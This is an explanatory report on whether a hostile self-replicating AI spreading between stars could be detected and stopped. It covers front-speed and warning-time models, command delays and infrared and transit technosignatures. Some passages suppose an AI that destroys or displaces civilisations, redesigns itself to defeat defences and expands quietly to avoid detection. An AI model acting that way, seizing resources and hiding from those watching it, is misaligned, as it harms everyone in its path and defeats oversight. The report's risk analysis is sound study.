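# Could a hostile AI spreading through the galaxy be detected and stopped?

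## What is a hostile expanding AI, and why do people worry about one?

A hostile expanding AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that copies itself from star to star and destroys or displaces whatever it meets. Nobody knows of one. The concept combines two older ideas: the self-copying spacecraft, which astronomers and physicists have argued about for decades, and the fear that a very capable AI might pursue aims hostile to people, either because its makers made a mistake or because they intended it. With no example to study, people have to rely on physics, mathematical models, sky surveys and plain argument, some of which deserve more weight than others.

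The AI would travel in self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how a machine could build a copy of itself but never applied the idea to space. Such a probe flies to a star, mines its planets and asteroids, builds copies of itself and sends them on to other stars. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) includes control by an artificial intelligence in its definition. All the machines descended from a hostile AI's first probes make up its swarm, and a seed is the smallest package of machinery from which the swarm could regrow. A defender who destroys everything except one seed has only delayed the swarm's spread.

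A self-copying machine with no intelligence would already be a problem, much as a weed is. An intelligent one could also choose its targets, attacking a system with telescopes and shipyards before a barren one, and change its weapons when it met resistance. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, PhD student JordanStone (2025) cannot conceive of a defence against a probe that observes the defences and redesigns itself to beat them. Such a machine could hide, too. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that AI-run industry might spread between the stars in a form that astronomers would not easily notice.

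Intelligence could also make self-replicating probes safer. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) expects a highly intelligent probe to recognise when one of its offspring has become harmful. This offers some reassurance about probes that become harmful by accident, but none about a probe whose aims were bad from the start.

### Distances, energy and the speed of light

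A light year (ly) is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over 4 ly away, the disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 ly across, and the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million ly away. Physicists write *c* for the speed of light. A ship travelling at 0.1*c*, a tenth of that speed, would need more than forty years to reach the nearest star and a million years to cross the disc.

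This report assumes that nothing travels faster than light. The swarm therefore cannot coordinate an attack across the Galaxy in less than tens of thousands of years, and the same limit applies to the defenders' alarms, orders and rescue fleets. At best, an observer gets some warning time, which is the interval between the first light from the swarm reaching them and the swarm arriving.

Civilisations can also be ranked by energy use, as on the Kardashev scale, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. A type II civilisation uses the output of a star, and a type III that of a galaxy. A type II civilisation is usually imagined using a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures much or all of its light. Freeman Dyson suggested such a cloud in 1960, according to *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008), an article on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight.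 The Sun puts out roughly twenty trillion times the power that humanity now uses, so an AI that had enclosed even one star would have far more energy available than humanity does. It would also have to shed waste heat as infrared radiation, as any machine using energy does.

### From explorers to weapons

The idea appeared early in fiction. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Centauri Dreams counts among the first treatments of the theme, an automated factory shoots out pellets of tiny machines that build more factories. A character wonders whether some of the pellets might be leaving the planet. The scientific debate began with a more benign idea, Ronald Bracewell's 1960 proposal that civilisations might send messenger probes instead of radio signals. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that any civilisation that had set out to colonise the Galaxy would be here by now, and none is.

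In his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist", the physicist Frank Tipler combined the ideas of interstellar probes and machines that copy themselves. Building a probe for every star would bankrupt any civilisation, but if the probes could copy themselves from local material, it would pay only for the first few. If each probe made two copies at each stop, after 37 generations they would outnumber the Galaxy's hundred billion or so stars. Tipler assumed the probes would have intelligence comparable to a human's, and estimated that they could fill the Galaxy within 300 million years, a small part of its age. Since no such probe has been seen, he concluded that nobody had ever built one.

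Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that the machines were missing because nobody sensible would make them. If their numbers grew exponentially, the descendants of a single probe could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of themselves within 2 million years. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) repeats this figure, which depends on a much higher replication rate than Tipler had assumed. Exponential growth cannot last across a galaxy, however, because the number of stars within reach grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed. In the long run, front speed limits the swarm's growth. This is the average speed at which the edge of its territory advances, including stops for copying. A front moving at a twentieth of the speed of light would still cross the whole disc in 2 million years, so travel time alone does not rule the figure out.

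In the same year the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin included "deadly probes", machines built to kill, in a survey of possible reasons why we have not heard from aliens. Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories had already made such machines familiar to science fiction readers. According to Brin's summary, as quoted from Wikipedia in a reader's comment at Centauri Dreams (2026), nobody would hear alien radio in such a galaxy because its senders "were killed shortly after discovering radio". Sagan and Newman had worried about a different danger, that a harmless probe would go wrong as it was copied. Tipler thought careful engineering could remove that risk. Wiley, reviewing their dispute, lists three ways a runaway probe could arise, including deliberate release by a malevolent civilisation, but sets that one aside because neither side had it in mind. This is a fair reading of the debate,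 but it leaves a large gap in the account of the danger, since safeguards against copying errors would not restrain a builder who wants a runaway probe.

The novelist Charles Stross described a way to destroy all life in the galaxy in a 2015 blog post, "On the Great Filter, existential threats, and griefers". (A griefer is an online game player who deliberately spoils the game for others.) Cooper summarises the method in *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, written for the magazine *The Week*. A probe arrives at a star and breaks up the planets to build a Matrioshka brain, a shell of computers that captures all the starlight. The brain then searches neighbouring stars for oxygen, artificial radio signals and other signs of life. If it finds any, it fires a Nicoll-Dyson beam, a bank of lasers powered by the star's entire output, which has a range of hundreds of light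 years and can destroy an Earth-sized planet in under an hour. The probes keep copying themselves throughout, so a single builder would need to start the process only once.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the scenario was a concern, but he doubted that it could explain an empty sky. He argued that griefers who only sat and watched would do worse than griefers who at some point switched to rapid growth inside the region they controlled. Once one group had switched, its rivals would have little chance of stopping it. If Hanson is right, a swarm that starts as a silent exterminator probably ends as a fast-growing empire, which would be easier to see but no less dangerous to nearby civilisations.

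### Why anything would behave like this

Motive is the weakest part of the case for worrying. JordanStone thinks the most likely reason for unleashing something that affects the whole galaxy is to end suffering on an astronomical scale, but adds that the motive hardly matters if enough actors have enough time. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) gives two economic arguments that an AI built by another civilisation would be dangerous whatever its character.

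According to the dark forest hypothesis, named after Liu Cixin's novel, no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak neighbour may become strong very quickly. The safe course is therefore to stay silent and attack any civilisation that reveals itself. Naudé models this as a simple game in which Earth either broadcasts or stays quiet, and a listener who hears a broadcast can reply, ignore it or attack. If the listener attacks, Earth loses 1 and the listener gains a positive amount for removing a threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. Attacking is the listener's best move, but only because of these assumed payoffs. Naudé mentions that an attack could reveal the attacker's position, but the game leaves out this risk, and including it could change the listener's best move.

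The other argument is about competition for resources and doesn't depend on fear. Matter and energy are finite, civilisations that expand will crowd out those that do not, and even a peaceful civilisation might settle its neighbourhood to keep a worse one from getting there first. On this argument, the AI displaces whatever it meets to make room for itself. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, since many different goals would require more material. But it rests on incentives, not observation, and Naudé notes that the philosopher Toby Ord dismissed the alien version in one paragraph of his survey of existential risks.

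### How likely, and how bad?

JordanStone's post is the most systematic attempt to list what could end a galaxy-wide civilisation. It gives the chance that each danger is possible and the chance that it would end such a civilisation if somebody set it off.

| Danger | Possible at all | Would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
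| Conflict with alien intelligence | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay (empty space collapsing into a more stable state) | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter (a hypothetical form that converts ordinary matter on contact) | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |
| Altered fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% |

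These are guesses, as JordanStone says. The 10% for the speculative physics is a placeholder, and a more conservative author might have chosen 1%. Self-replicating machines and superintelligence are the only entries in the table with no doubt about whether they are possible, and a hostile expanding AI is both.

The post goes on to argue that disaster somewhere is close to certain, because a small chance per star system adds up over millions of systems and billions of years. Ord, commenting under the post, supplied a simple model. Suppose each settled planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone, and suppose that survivors can resettle whatever is lost. With *n* planets the risk to the whole civilisation per century is then roughly

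$$0.1^{n} + \left[1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{n}\right].$$

As the number of planets grows, the left-hand term, which is the chance that every planet fails in the same century, shrinks quickly, while the bracket, which is the chance that one planet's failure destroys the rest, keeps growing. Total risk falls from about 10% with one planet to a few in a million with six, then rises to about 63% with a million. Ord warns that the parameters are arbitrary. The bracket also applies only if whatever is released cannot be stopped, which is a reasonable assumption for vacuum decay but a disputed one for a swarm of machines.

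Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, disputes it. He thinks the chance that interstellar war favours the attacker is under half, and his best guess is that such conflicts are defence-dominant, meaning that protecting something takes far fewer resources than taking or destroying it. JordanStone holds that offence always wins once technology has matured, but concedes that this is a minority view among the people who have discussed it with the author. Both sides have only informal arguments.

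### Three situations that need separate answers

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different events. One is a breakout inside a settled galaxy, where one colony among many releases the AI, by accident or on purpose. The neighbouring colonies have their own industry and telescopes, and may have prepared. Finnveden has this situation in mind when he says that an advanced civilisation could probably monitor for the machines' weapons and destroy them before they became too strong. But every settled system is also one more place where a breakout can begin.

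Tipler's argument is set in an empty galaxy, where there is nobody along the way to raise the alarm or fight. So is Stross's, in so far as the victims are young civilisations that have only just discovered radio. Wiley cites estimates of between 4 million and 300 million years for self-replicating probes to fill the Galaxy. *Fermi and Lotka* predicts a slower spread because of accidents and losses, which also slow the spread of living species. Humanity's existence is some evidence that no aggressive swarm was launched in the Milky Way long ago, since it should have reached the Solar System already. It is little evidence against a recent launch, and none against one that might start from Earth.

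Then there is arrival from another galaxy. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models this with three quantities: how often a galaxy gives rise to an "infection", how fast the infection spreads, and how early in cosmic history the first could begin. Infection here covers anything self-propagating that leaves a region unable to produce observers, so a hostile AI would count. A galaxy is still untouched today only if it has produced no infection of its own and no front has reached it from outside. If $X_{\text{self}}$ and $X_{\text{wave}}$ are the expected numbers of each, the infected fraction of all galaxies is

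$$f = 1 - e^{-(X_{\text{self}} + X_{\text{wave}})}.$$

The expected number of arriving fronts rises with the cube of their speed, because a front twice as fast can come from eight times the volume. Kipping finds that infections spreading at 0.1c, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, would have reached half the Universe by now if they arose more often than about once per million galaxies. Near the speed of light, once per billion galaxies would be enough. The calculation accounts for the expansion of space, which slows every front, but nobody has measured the infection rate it uses as an input. A swarm coming this way could have the material and energy of an entire galaxy behind it, and no defender in the Milky Way could reach its origin in time.

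## How fast could it spread, and how much warning would there be?

Kipping's model takes the speed of an infection as an input. Inside a galaxy, three quantities determine that speed: the length of a typical hop between stars, *d*; the cruise speed of the probes, *v*; and the replication time, τ, which is how long a newly arrived probe needs before its copies can leave. Each hop costs *d*/*v* years of flight and τ years of work, so the front speed is

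$$u = \frac{d}{d/v + \tau}.$$

Suppose each hop is 10 light-years long. A probe that flies at 0.1c spends 100 years in flight, and if it then takes 500 years to copy itself, the front advances at 0.017c and crosses the Galaxy in about 6 million years. A probe that flies at 0.5c and copies itself in 10 years completes each hop in 30 years, so its front advances at 0.33c and crosses the Galaxy in about 300,000 years. The second front moves twenty times as fast as the first, although its probes fly only five times as fast, because they also take less time to copy themselves.

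Most of that difference comes from the time spent at each star. If the slow probe could fly at the speed of light but still needed 500 years at each star, its front would speed up only from 0.017c to 0.020c. If it kept its original speed but copied itself in 10 years, the front would reach 0.091c. The slow swarm could also advance faster by making longer hops. If it flew 100 ly at a time and left the stars in between for later, its front would move at 0.067c, four times its original rate.

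*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) takes the figure of 500 years from a fusion-powered self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas described in 1980, whose replicating machinery weighed 500 tonnes. The probe would spend most of that time accumulating fuel, and the paper describes Freitas's assumptions as extraordinarily conservative. Nobody has produced a comparable design for a ten-year probe. The formula also slightly overestimates how fast the swarm would spread, since it assumes that the hops run in a straight line and that every probe finds what it needs on arrival.

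### What the published estimates assume

Wiley's range of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the Galaxy corresponds to average front speeds between 0.025c and 0.0003c. Tipler's estimate is at the slow end. The 500-year probe, which takes 6 million years, is near the fast end, and the ten-year probe is more than ten times faster than anything in the range. More recently, in the Aeon essay *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Jay Olson expects self-replicating probes to fill the Milky Way in less than a million years, which requires a front faster than 0.1c. These estimates differ because they are based on different assumptions about engines and replication times, with little disagreement about physics.

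*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) simulates the process star by star. The probes start at the speed of Voyager 1, about 0.00003c, in a box of up to 200,000 stars. They gather material from interstellar gas on the way and release a finished copy on arrival, so replication adds no time. Some probes brake at every star and accelerate again. Others never brake and use each star as a slingshot. They swing around the moving star and leave with part of its motion added to their own, which over many encounters can bring them to about 0.01c.

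A single probe that braked at every star needed about 10 billion years to visit the whole box, while a self-replicating fleet needed between 5 and 10 million. When probes used slingshots to the nearest star, replication cut the time from 100 million years to 1 million. Nicholson and Forgan extrapolated to the whole Galaxy from how these times grew with the number of stars, and got about 100 million years for the braking fleet and 10 million for the slingshot fleet. They call this a rough extrapolation, and the braking figure cannot be right. At 0.00003c a probe covers only 3,000 ly in 100 million years and would need over 3 billion years to cross the disc. Scaling by the number of stars treats the Galaxy as a larger box of the same density, but the real disc is thin and very wide. The slingshot figure is possible only if the probes travel at close to 0.01c for nearly the whole journey. The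 simulation is good evidence that replication makes exploration a hundred to a thousand times faster, but rather poor evidence of how long it would take in the Milky Way.

Reaching the last 1% of the stars added about 40% to the time in the braking case and nearly tripled it in the slingshot case. This happened because a rule let a probe claim a distant star and so keep a closer probe away from it. A badly organised swarm might therefore leave stars far behind its front untouched for a long time, which might matter to anyone trying to survive. Better organisation could avoid the delay.

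### Launching at every star from one place

The swarm could launch probes at every target from a single star instead of spreading by short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg, who proposed this plan for human colonization of other galaxies, point out that a probe uses energy only to speed up and slow down, so reaching a distant target takes hardly more energy than reaching a near one. The plan would work equally well for a hostile AI.

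The plan begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and turn it into more collectors, which power more mining. After 31 years Mercury is gone and a Dyson swarm surrounds the Sun, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four years. Electromagnetic guns powered by the swarm then fire the probes, so each probe needs fuel only for braking. Each probe's replicating machinery weighs 30 grams, a mass Armstrong and Sandberg chose by analogy with living things, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, and the guns lose half of that.

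| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies targeted | Energy for all launches | Time using the whole Dyson swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 1.37 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours |

These totals include spare probes, two for each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 0.99c, where collisions are most dangerous. If the replicator weighs 500 tonnes, as in Freitas's design, the fusion launches take 11,400 years of the swarm's power instead of six hours. The replicator's mass is therefore the most important assumption, and nobody has yet built a replicator of any size.

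Armstrong and Sandberg expect a similar campaign against the stars of one galaxy to take about as long, with probes reaching nearly every star in two or three generations. They do not give the energy required, but their rocket figures suggest that a Dyson swarm around a single star could supply it. Launching one light, fusion-braked probe at 0.5c for each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would take about 18 minutes of the swarm's power. With 500-tonne machinery, it would take some 600 years. At 0.1c, with fission brakes, the light probes would need less than a second of the swarm's power and the heavy ones about four months.

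Dust is a more serious obstacle than energy. The model probe can survive an impact with the energy of a hand grenade explosion. A grain of about a millionth of a milligram delivers that much energy at 0.99c, but at 0.1c it would have to be some 1,200 times heavier. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated probe losses for the nearly empty space between galaxies, and they concede that the denser matter inside a galaxy may make it unfeasible to launch the intergalactic probes directly from the Sun. They suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Galaxy (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). A swarm crossing the Milky Way's disc would have to stay in the dust, so it would need either good shielding or a lower speed.

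Direct launch avoids the delay of stopping to replicate. At a cruise speed of 0.1c, the most distant stars in the disc fall after 1 million years, compared with 6 million years for the hopping swarm with 500-year stops. A star system can also be attacked from thousands of light years away while its neighbours are still untouched.

### Self-replicating hardware in 2026

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that can build a working copy of itself from raw rock, let alone do so at another star after a century in flight. There are only designs. NASA drew up a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, and Freitas's probe built on it. At a much smaller scale, Ralph Merkle and Freitas designed a molecular assembler with a mass of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, far lighter than a bacterium, but Armstrong and Sandberg knew of no way to build it.

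Nicholson and Forgan took the progress of 3D printing as a sign that machines complex enough to copy themselves might be possible in the coming centuries. Olson imagines a launch late in this century, though he too lists self-replicating machines among the breakthroughs that have yet to happen. As proof that self-replication is possible, Olson cites insects, and Armstrong and Sandberg cite seeds and bacteria. This is a fair argument that matter can copy itself, but it does not provide a replication time for a machine on an airless asteroid, and the front speed of a hopping swarm depends most on that number.

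### How much warning

Let the swarm set out from a star at distance *D* from an observer. Its first light arrives after *D*/*c* years and the swarm itself after *D*/*v* years. The warning time is the difference:

$$W = D\left(\frac{1}{v} - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

Here *v* is the speed of whatever arrives first. That is the front speed if the swarm spreads only by hops, or the cruise speed if it also fires probes straight at the observer. An observer 50,000 ly away would have almost 3 million years of warning of the 500-year swarm if it spreads only by hops, but 450,000 years if it launches probes directly at 0.1c.

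| Speed of approach | Warning from 50,000 ly | Distance left when the first light arrives | Speed at which the front seems to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017c | 2.95 million years | 49,000 ly | 0.017c |
| 0.1c | 450,000 years | 45,000 ly | 0.11c |
| 0.33c | 100,000 years | 33,000 ly | 0.5c |
| 0.9c | 5,600 years | 5,000 ly | 9c |
| 0.99c | 505 years | 500 ly | 99c |
| 0.999c | 50 years | 50 ly | 999c |

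Raising the speed ninefold, from 0.1c to 0.9c, cuts the warning by a factor of about 80. Each further nine in the speed (0.99c, then 0.999c) cuts the remaining warning by about nine-tenths. Dust may rule out the speeds in the bottom rows inside the disc, so the upper rows are probably the better guide to an attack from within the Milky Way. Distance matters as much as speed. If the AI breaks out in a neighbouring system 10 ly away, the warning is 90 years at 0.1c and 13 months at 0.9c.

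In a talk on space warfare for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin considers a projectile fired at 0.9c from 2.5 million light years away, roughly the distance of Andromeda, and says the defender would have up to 250,000 years of warning. The correct figure is about 278,000 years, because the projectile is still 250,000 light years away when the light of its launch arrives, and it covers that distance at 0.9c. The published figure seems to treat the remaining distance in light years as a time in years. The error is small at 0.9c, but for a swarm moving at 0.1c from the same distance, the same mistake would give 2.25 million years of warning instead of 22.5 million.

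All these warning times assume that the swarm becomes visible when it sets out and that somebody notices the first light, which depends on what the swarm gives off and who is looking. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, allows for a delay between the arrival of probes and any change that a distant astronomer could see. He sets it to zero for most purposes because it makes little difference over the distances between galaxies, but it could matter a great deal within one galaxy. If the launch goes unseen and the first captured systems take 500 years to become conspicuous, the warning of a swarm approaching at 0.99c from 50,000 ly away falls from 505 years to about five. An AI that first builds a Dyson swarm in order to launch might instead be seen during construction. In Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, that would add as much as 31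 years of warning, which is negligible at 0.1c but a large gain at 0.999c.

### Why the picture is out of date

An observer who sees the front at a distance *R* is seeing light that left it *R*/*c* years ago. The front has kept moving since then, so its true distance is *R*(1 − *v*/*c*). A front that appears to be 10,000 ly away is really 9,000 ly away if it moves at 0.1*c*. If it moves at 0.9*c*, it is really 1,000 ly away and will arrive in about 1,100 years.

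The same delay makes the front seem to approach faster than it does. Light from a point that the front has reached, at a distance *x* from its origin, sets out *x*/*v* years after the launch but has *x* less far to travel. It therefore arrives *x*(1/*v* − 1/*c*) years after the first light, and an observer who divides the distance by the time finds an apparent speed of

$$v_{\text{app}} = \frac{v}{1 - v/c}.$$

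A swarm approaching at 0.9c appears to move at 9c, although nothing has travelled faster than light. The observer sees tens of thousands of years of the swarm's history compressed into the 5,600 years before it arrives. Astronomers see the same illusion in jets of gas that galaxies shoot almost straight at the Earth. An observer who understands the illusion can calculate the true speed from the apparent one. Otherwise, they might conclude that the laws of physics had failed, or assume the swarm is where it appears to be and plan for an enemy ten times further away than it is.

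The swarm's territory also looks misshapen. Its far edge is moving away from the observer, so light from there has further and further to travel. An edge receding at a true speed *v* appears to move at only *v*/(1 + *v*/*c*), which is 0.47c when *v* is 0.9c. At that speed, a spherical territory appears to stretch nineteen times as far from its origin on the near side as on the far side. Olson derives the exact apparent shape for expanding regions of galaxies, whose visible size is greatest just before they reach the observer.

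### Fast swarms are seldom seen coming

The warning formula has a counterpart for the whole Universe. In Olson's geometry, an expanding civilisation is visible from Earth only if it started early enough for its light to have reached us but late enough that it has not yet arrived itself. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) gives the fraction of all visible places and times that meet this second condition as 1 − *v*³, where *v* is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The fraction is 99.9% at 0.1c, 27% at 0.9c and 3% at 0.99c. An observer who has not yet been reached therefore has little chance of seeing a very fast expansion in progress.

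*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from when humanity appeared. Assuming we appeared at about the average time for civilisations like ours, we would probably see an expanding civilisation only if intergalactic expansion were practical but limited to about 0.3c. Faster-expanding civilisations would have to be rarer, or they would have filled space before most species like ours could appear.

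*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) starts from the fact that nobody sees civilisations spreading over large parts of the sky. Slow ones would be visible for a long time before they arrived, so if any exist, they are probably fast. The swarms that best fit what astronomers see would therefore give defenders the least warning. But this inference assumes that expansion is conspicuous, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* rejects that assumption. If it is right, a slow swarm could be approaching without being conspicuous to anyone.

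### What the delay does to command

A defender who has been warned still has to organise a response across the same distances. If the headquarters is in the middle of the Galaxy and an outpost is 25,000 ly away, the outpost waits 50,000 years for a reply to its first message. If the headquarters sends a fleet at 0.5c as soon as it gets the message, the fleet arrives 75,000 years after the message was sent. In the 50,000 years before the reply arrives, a front moving at 0.33c advances nearly 17,000 ly, and one moving at 0.017c advances about 830 ly. Organising a response between galaxies is hopeless. Olson warns that anyone who sends probes to the nearest large galaxy should not expect even a photograph for at least 5 million years.

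Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, examined a related problem. According to the zoo hypothesis, alien civilisations have agreed to leave the Earth alone, and such an agreement would be easier to explain if the oldest civilisation had imposed its culture on all the later ones. Forgan asked whether light would allow it. If two civilisations arise a time *t* apart and at a distance *r* from each other, the sign of

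$$H = c^2t^2 - r^2$$

settles the matter. When *H* is positive, the older civilisation can get a message to the younger one before the younger can receive it, and when it is negative the younger one grows up without outside influence. Replacing *c* by the speed of a spacecraft gives the stricter condition for being there in person.

Forgan simulated up to 10,000 civilisations placed at random in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy and found that the chain of influence from each civilisation to the next broke repeatedly. It also broke in all 30 runs of a more detailed simulation in which civilisations were scarce. He concluded that no single culture could dominate the whole Galaxy unless one early civilisation survived for an extremely long time, although regional blocs could form.

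His numbers warrant some caution. He converts an *H* of about 2,000 square kiloparsecs into roughly 50 million years of advance signalling, but light crosses the corresponding 45 kiloparsecs in only about 150,000 years. If the same error affects the simulations, they overstate how often a message comes too late. The condition is still sound, and it applies to orders as well as to culture. An order is useful only if it arrives before the event it concerns, and for an attack, *t* is the time left before it happens.

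When a swarm advances in hops, a defending commander must be close enough to the front to receive a report and send back orders before the next hop. The slow front takes 600 years to advance 10 ly, so with messages travelling at light speed the commander can be up to 300 ly away. The fast front takes 30 years, which reduces the limit to 15 ly. Even against the slow swarm, covering the galactic disc would take nearly 30,000 separate commands, before allowing for the disc's thickness. A commander further back could still set general policy or move reserves into a region that the front will reach in a hundred thousand years, but could not direct the fighting.

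Reinforcements have a range of their own. Suppose that an outpost calls for help as soon as it sees the swarm's first light, and that the rescuers fly as fast as the swarm. The call and the flight must together take no longer than the warning time, so the help can come from no further away than

$$r = D\,\frac{1 - v/c}{1 + v/c}.$$

If a swarm starts 50,000 light-years from a region that calls for help on first seeing it, rescuers travelling at the swarm's speed can arrive before it from up to about 41,000 light-years away at 0.1c, 2,600 at 0.9c and 250 at 0.99c. Rescuers who see the swarm themselves can set off before the call arrives, which extends the range, but at the higher speeds it still covers only a small part of the Galaxy. Distant allies can therefore be of real help against a slow swarm if they set off promptly, but each region has to fight a very fast one with whatever it already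 has.

The swarm is subject to the same delays. Nicholson and Forgan gave their probes instant knowledge of one another's positions, but acknowledged that this was unrealistic and suggested that real probes could leave beacons or data stores at the stars they had visited. Their probes spread without a chain of command because each carried the same simple instructions. A hostile AI could work in this way without consulting its origin, but it could not share a discovery at once. If its machines found a way to beat the defences at one star, the news would take a thousand years to reach machines 1,000 ly away. A defender's warning about the new weapon, sent from the same place at the same moment, would arrive there just as soon.

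## What would give the swarm away, and how well could it hide?

Defenders can pass on a warning only if one of them has detected a sign of the swarm, and what they can detect depends on what the swarm is doing. At a star, its machines give off heat and block light. Between stars, it consists of a few cold objects that are detectable mainly when they speed up or slow down. Astronomers call any observable trace of technology a technosignature. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) catalogue the proposed technosignatures in *The Search for Technosignatures* and warn that some of the ideas are mature and others speculative. The detection ranges in this section are calculations, because nobody has confirmed a detection of a technosignature.

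### Heat, shadow and dust

Waste heat is the hardest sign to suppress. At temperature *T*, the power *P* that a surface of area *A* can radiate is at most

$$P = A\sigma T^4,$$

where σ is a constant of nature. An AI could hide by running its radiators cold, which makes them harder to tell from natural dust, but halving the temperature takes sixteen times the area. At 300 K, about room temperature, the radiators for a whole star's output could use 400 grams of material per square metre if the AI took apart a planet the size of Mercury. At 100 K the same planet would supply 5 grams per square metre, a sixteenth of the weight of office paper.

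Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, calculated that IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983, could have found a complete Dyson swarm as luminous as the Sun from about 1,000 ly away. A million Sun-like stars lie within that distance. The range is proportional to the square root of the power the swarm gives off, so on brightness alone, a swarm that used 1% of its star's light would be visible from 100 ly. Human industry would be visible from about 14 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, which is closer than Uranus. In practice it would be harder to detect than that, because the Earth also gives off about 6,000 times as much heat from the sunlight it absorbs. Newer telescopes can see further, but the same square-root law applies to them.

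The collectors also dim the star. If they take a tenth of its light, the star becomes a tenth fainter and the missing tenth comes out as infrared. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) looks for this combination in visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite and infrared measurements from WISE, a successor to IRAS. It searches for swarms that absorb between 1% and 90% of the starlight. Gaia also measures distances, which astronomers use to work out a star's true brightness. However, natural dust also absorbs visible light and glows in the infrared, and *Project Hephaistos* (2024) adds that an unrelated source behind the star can supply the extra infrared. Small swarms are the hardest to distinguish from these natural sources, although they are also the most useful to find.

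A single large structure would dim its star each time it passed in front. One as wide as Jupiter would block about 1% of a Sun-like star's light, and one as wide as the Earth less than 0.01%. Planet-hunting telescopes can measure dips of this size at bright stars hundreds of light years away, but only if the structure's orbit crosses the line of sight. The chance of that is about 1 in 200 if it orbits as far from its star as the Earth does from the Sun. A swarm of small collectors on many orbits would block some light in every direction, but the dimming would be smooth, with no distinct dips.

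Dust from careless mining might reveal the swarm before its collectors did, because dust has a large surface area for its mass. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 10¹⁹ kg of grains one micrometre in radius would intercept 1% of the sunlight. That is roughly the mass of an asteroid 200 km wide, or 1/30,000 of the mass of Mercury. The AI would have good reasons to contain its dust, since dust is building material and also wears down collectors. Colliding asteroids produce the same kind of cloud, so a dusty star would justify only a closer look.

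### Launch beams

A swarm could push its probes by shining lasers on large reflective sails. Some of the light could miss the sails, and astronomers have proposed looking for this leakage. Vidal and colleagues point out that a beam that fits its sail exactly leaks nothing, so the search works only if the builder makes mistakes.

The beam is also extremely narrow. A laser array 100 km wide, working at a wavelength of one micrometre, produces a beam only about 2,300 km across at a distance of 10 ly. Anyone outside the beam sees nothing, and that probably includes the target. The launcher has to aim at where the star will be when the probe arrives, a century later at 0.1c. The light takes only ten years, and because stars near the Sun drift past one another at around 20 km per second, it misses the star by nearly 400 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. A defender could try to intercept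 the beam with outposts far from the star, but they would have to cover a huge area.

The electromagnetic guns in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan use no beam, but the Dyson swarm that powers them would be easier to see than the launches.

### Craft between the stars

Once a craft has stopped accelerating, it gives off very little, though collisions with interstellar gas still warm its front surface. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (Hoang and Loeb, 2020) gives this heating as proportional to the craft's frontal area, the gas density and the cube of the speed. For a craft 20 metres across moving at 0.1c through gas with one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, the formula gives about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric kettles use.

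The craft becomes visible only when it is very close. Hoang and Loeb calculate that the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) could detect an object of about 400 metres, moving at a tenth of the speed of light, from 100 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, although the summary of their paper gives the size as 100 metres. At that distance and speed, the object would arrive in less than six days. An object passing by would cross the sky quickly, and most sky surveys discard anything that moves so fast. One coming straight at the telescope would hardly move across the sky, so it would be easier to follow.

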